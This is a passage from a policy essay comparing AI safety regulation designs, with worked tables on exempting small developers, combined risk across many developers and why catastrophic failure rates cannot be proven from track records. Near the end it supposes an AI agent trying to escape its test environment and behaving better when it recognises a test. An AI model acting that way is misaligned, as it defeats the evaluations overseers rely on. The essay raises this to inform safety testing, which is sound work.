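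LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends using computation as a first filter and then testing what the models can do. Testing measures danger more directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a developer has a good reason not to look for dangerous abilities if it comes under a law only when it finds one. An outside organisation could do the testing instead. The law could require a short test for every developer that releases a capable model, and impose expensive duties only on those whose models do badly. This would burden harmless start-ups less than the full rules and miss fewer dangerous ones than a size exemption.

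### Four designs compared

The choice of rule is easier to think about with an example. Imagine a small developer with 30 employees, one million users and no earlier models, and a large one with 5,000 employees, 100 million users and several earlier models. With no rule, the small developer has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and the large one has a 1% chance. The regulator could choose among four rules:

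- Exempt the small developer, and require the large one to reduce its chance of an accident to 0.5%.
- Set the same limit of 0.5% for both.
- Set the same limit for both, but tell each developer what chance of an accident to assume at the start, based on the record of similar developers. The FAA does this for new rockets. Here the regulator assumes 4% for newcomers and 1% for experienced developers, so the small developer needs safeguards that reduce the risk eightfold and the large one needs safeguards that halve it.
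- Set a stricter limit for the large developer because its product reaches more people, for example 0.05%, and keep 0.5% for the small one.

The table shows the results if both developers just meet the rules. The fourth column shows the result if an accident harms one user in a thousand, which is 1,000 people for the small developer and 100,000 for the large one. The last column shows the result if any accident harms 100,000 people, however many users the developer has.

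| Rule | Small developer's yearly chance of an accident | Large developer's yearly chance | Average number harmed per year, if harm depends on users | Average number harmed per year, if every accident harms 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2% | 1% | 1,020 | 3,000 |
| Exempt the small developer | 2% | 0.5% | 520 | 2,500 |
| One limit for both | 0.5% | 0.5% | 505 | 1,000 |
| One limit, with an assumed starting chance | 0.25% | 0.5% | 503 | 750 |
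| Stricter limit for the large developer | 0.5% | 0.05% | 55 | 550 |

Compared with one limit for both, the exemption adds only 15 injured people a year if harm depends on the number of users, but 1,500 if it does not. An exemption is therefore much easier to defend for faults such as bad medical advice, which mostly hurt the product's users. It is hard to defend for a model that could help a single malicious user start an epidemic.

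California's law is about the second kind of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The number of customers a developer has, or how much they pay, is a poor indicator of whether its model could do this.

Exempting small developers benefits them and their investors, while the public bears the extra risk. Large developers lose some of their advantage over new rivals. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ operations or arrange their business to avoid reaching $500 million in revenue. A company could also split itself into several smaller ones. California makes this harder by including affiliates, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because so few companies are involved. The stricter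 duties can also apply late, because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue. A company that grew from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not have these duties until 2028.

Under **one limit for all**, the public gains protection from both developers, and a careful small company can show customers that it is as safe as a large one. Small developers lose most if proving their safety is expensive. A developer that estimates its own risk can also cheat easily by choosing convenient assumptions, or exceed the limit through an honest mistake. If the small developer sincerely believed that its starting chance was 1%, it would halve the risk and report that it had met the limit, but its true chance would be 1%. Outside assessors would help, provided that they did not depend on the developer as the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX depended on Boeing.

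**An assumed starting chance** corrects for newcomers' optimism and rewards a good record whatever the company's size. But an unusually careful newcomer has to behave as if it were typical. In the example, the small developer ends up twice as safe as the limit requires and pays for the extra safety. Established companies gain, which could reduce competition. Developers would have a reason to hide incidents that would spoil their record, to compare themselves with safer companies, or to buy a firm with a good record. A company with a very bad record could close and start again as a newcomer. Regulators could prevent some of this by making the record follow the senior staff as well as the company.

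**Stricter limits for large developers** prevent the most harm of the options in the table, but mainly because they require much more of the large developer, which has to cut its risk twentyfold. Small developers gain time to grow before the strictest limit applies. Users of popular products also gain, unless the developer withdraws a useful product because it cannot meet the limit. A large developer could avoid the rule by selling through other companies or by letting anyone download its model, so that nobody knows how many people use it. The regulator would also learn the number of users only after release, when it may be too late to change how the developer trained the model.

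A regulator could combine these rules by applying one limit to dangers that do not depend on the number of users and, for dangers that do, a stricter limit to widely used products. It could also pay part of a small developer's testing costs, which would address the complaint about compliance costs without leaving a dangerous model untested.

### The total risk from many developers

As with rocket launches, a limit on each developer does not limit the risk from all of them together. If n developers each have a yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is:

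**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose a law allows each developer a chance of 0.1% a year, or one in a thousand. Ten developers that just meet it have a combined chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. The table extends this to other numbers of developers and to a period of ten years:

| Number of developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
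| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 86% |

A law that limited the risk of each model would have the same problem. If there are 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, as Epoch projects, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is also about 18%.

Accidents may not be independent, because developers use similar methods and hire from the same universities. In the extreme case, either all ten developers would have a catastrophe in a given year or none would. The chance of any catastrophe in a year would then be only 0.1%, but a year with catastrophes would have ten instead of one. The long-run average would still be one per century.

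One exempt developer can add as much risk as all the covered developers combined. If ten developers each just meet the limit of 0.1% and an eleventh, which the law does not cover, has a 1% chance, the total rises from about 1% to about 2%.

A regulator could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among developers. To keep the total at 0.1%, ten developers would each have to stay at about 0.01%. An eleventh would reduce everyone's share by 9%, so existing developers would have a strong reason to oppose new ones. The regulator could sell the shares, but rich companies would buy most of them. The regulator would also have to treat companies with the same owner as one developer, or a company could double its share by splitting in two.

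Encouraging competition is one of the main reasons for exempting small developers, but an exemption that succeeds in this will increase the number of developers, and so the total risk, unless each one becomes safer as the number grows. More developers may still be worth having, since competition has other benefits and can prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but lawmakers should weigh the added risk against these benefits.

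### Why developers cannot prove that catastrophes are rare

All of these limits assume that somebody can tell whether a developer meets them. For catastrophes, a developer's record can't provide the answer. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this must be no more than 5%:

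**n = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − p)**

For a failure rate of 0.1%, n is 2,995. n is approximately 3 ÷ p, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many trials. One failure during the trials would raise n to about 4,700.

The polio vaccine manufacturers could use this kind of reasoning because they made many lots and could discard any that failed. If the limit is a yearly chance of catastrophe, each trial takes a year. A developer would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that it met a limit of 0.1%. Ten equally safe developers could combine their records and show this in about 300 years, but only if they did not change their methods during that time.

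Large and small developers share this problem, because a large company can pay for more tests but cannot accumulate years of operation any faster. The rule that assumes a starting probability has the same weakness. No AI developer has caused a catastrophe of the size these laws describe, so the 4% and 1% in the example would have to be based on someone's judgement, unlike the FAA's figures for rockets.

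Developers can gather much more evidence about smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe. For example, a tester could give an AI agent 3,000 tasks and count how often it tries to escape from its test environment. If it never tries, the tester can be 95% confident that the agent would try on fewer than 0.1% of such tasks, provided it does not behave better because it recognises the test.

A low rate per task may still mean a high rate per year. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year and it tries to escape on 0.1% of them, it will make 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, the yearly chance is about 10%, a hundred times the limit. Nobody knows how likely an attempt is to succeed, and that depends on the developer's other safeguards. More customers mean more attempts, which is a good argument for testing widely used models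 more thoroughly.

Because nobody can yet measure the risk, rules that collect evidence may be more useful at first than precise limits. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a law of this kind, under which companies choose and disclose their safety practices, and the government checks their claims and collects incident reports. If small developers do not have to report their accidents, or face no fine for hiding them, regulators will have little evidence to judge whether exempting them was safe.
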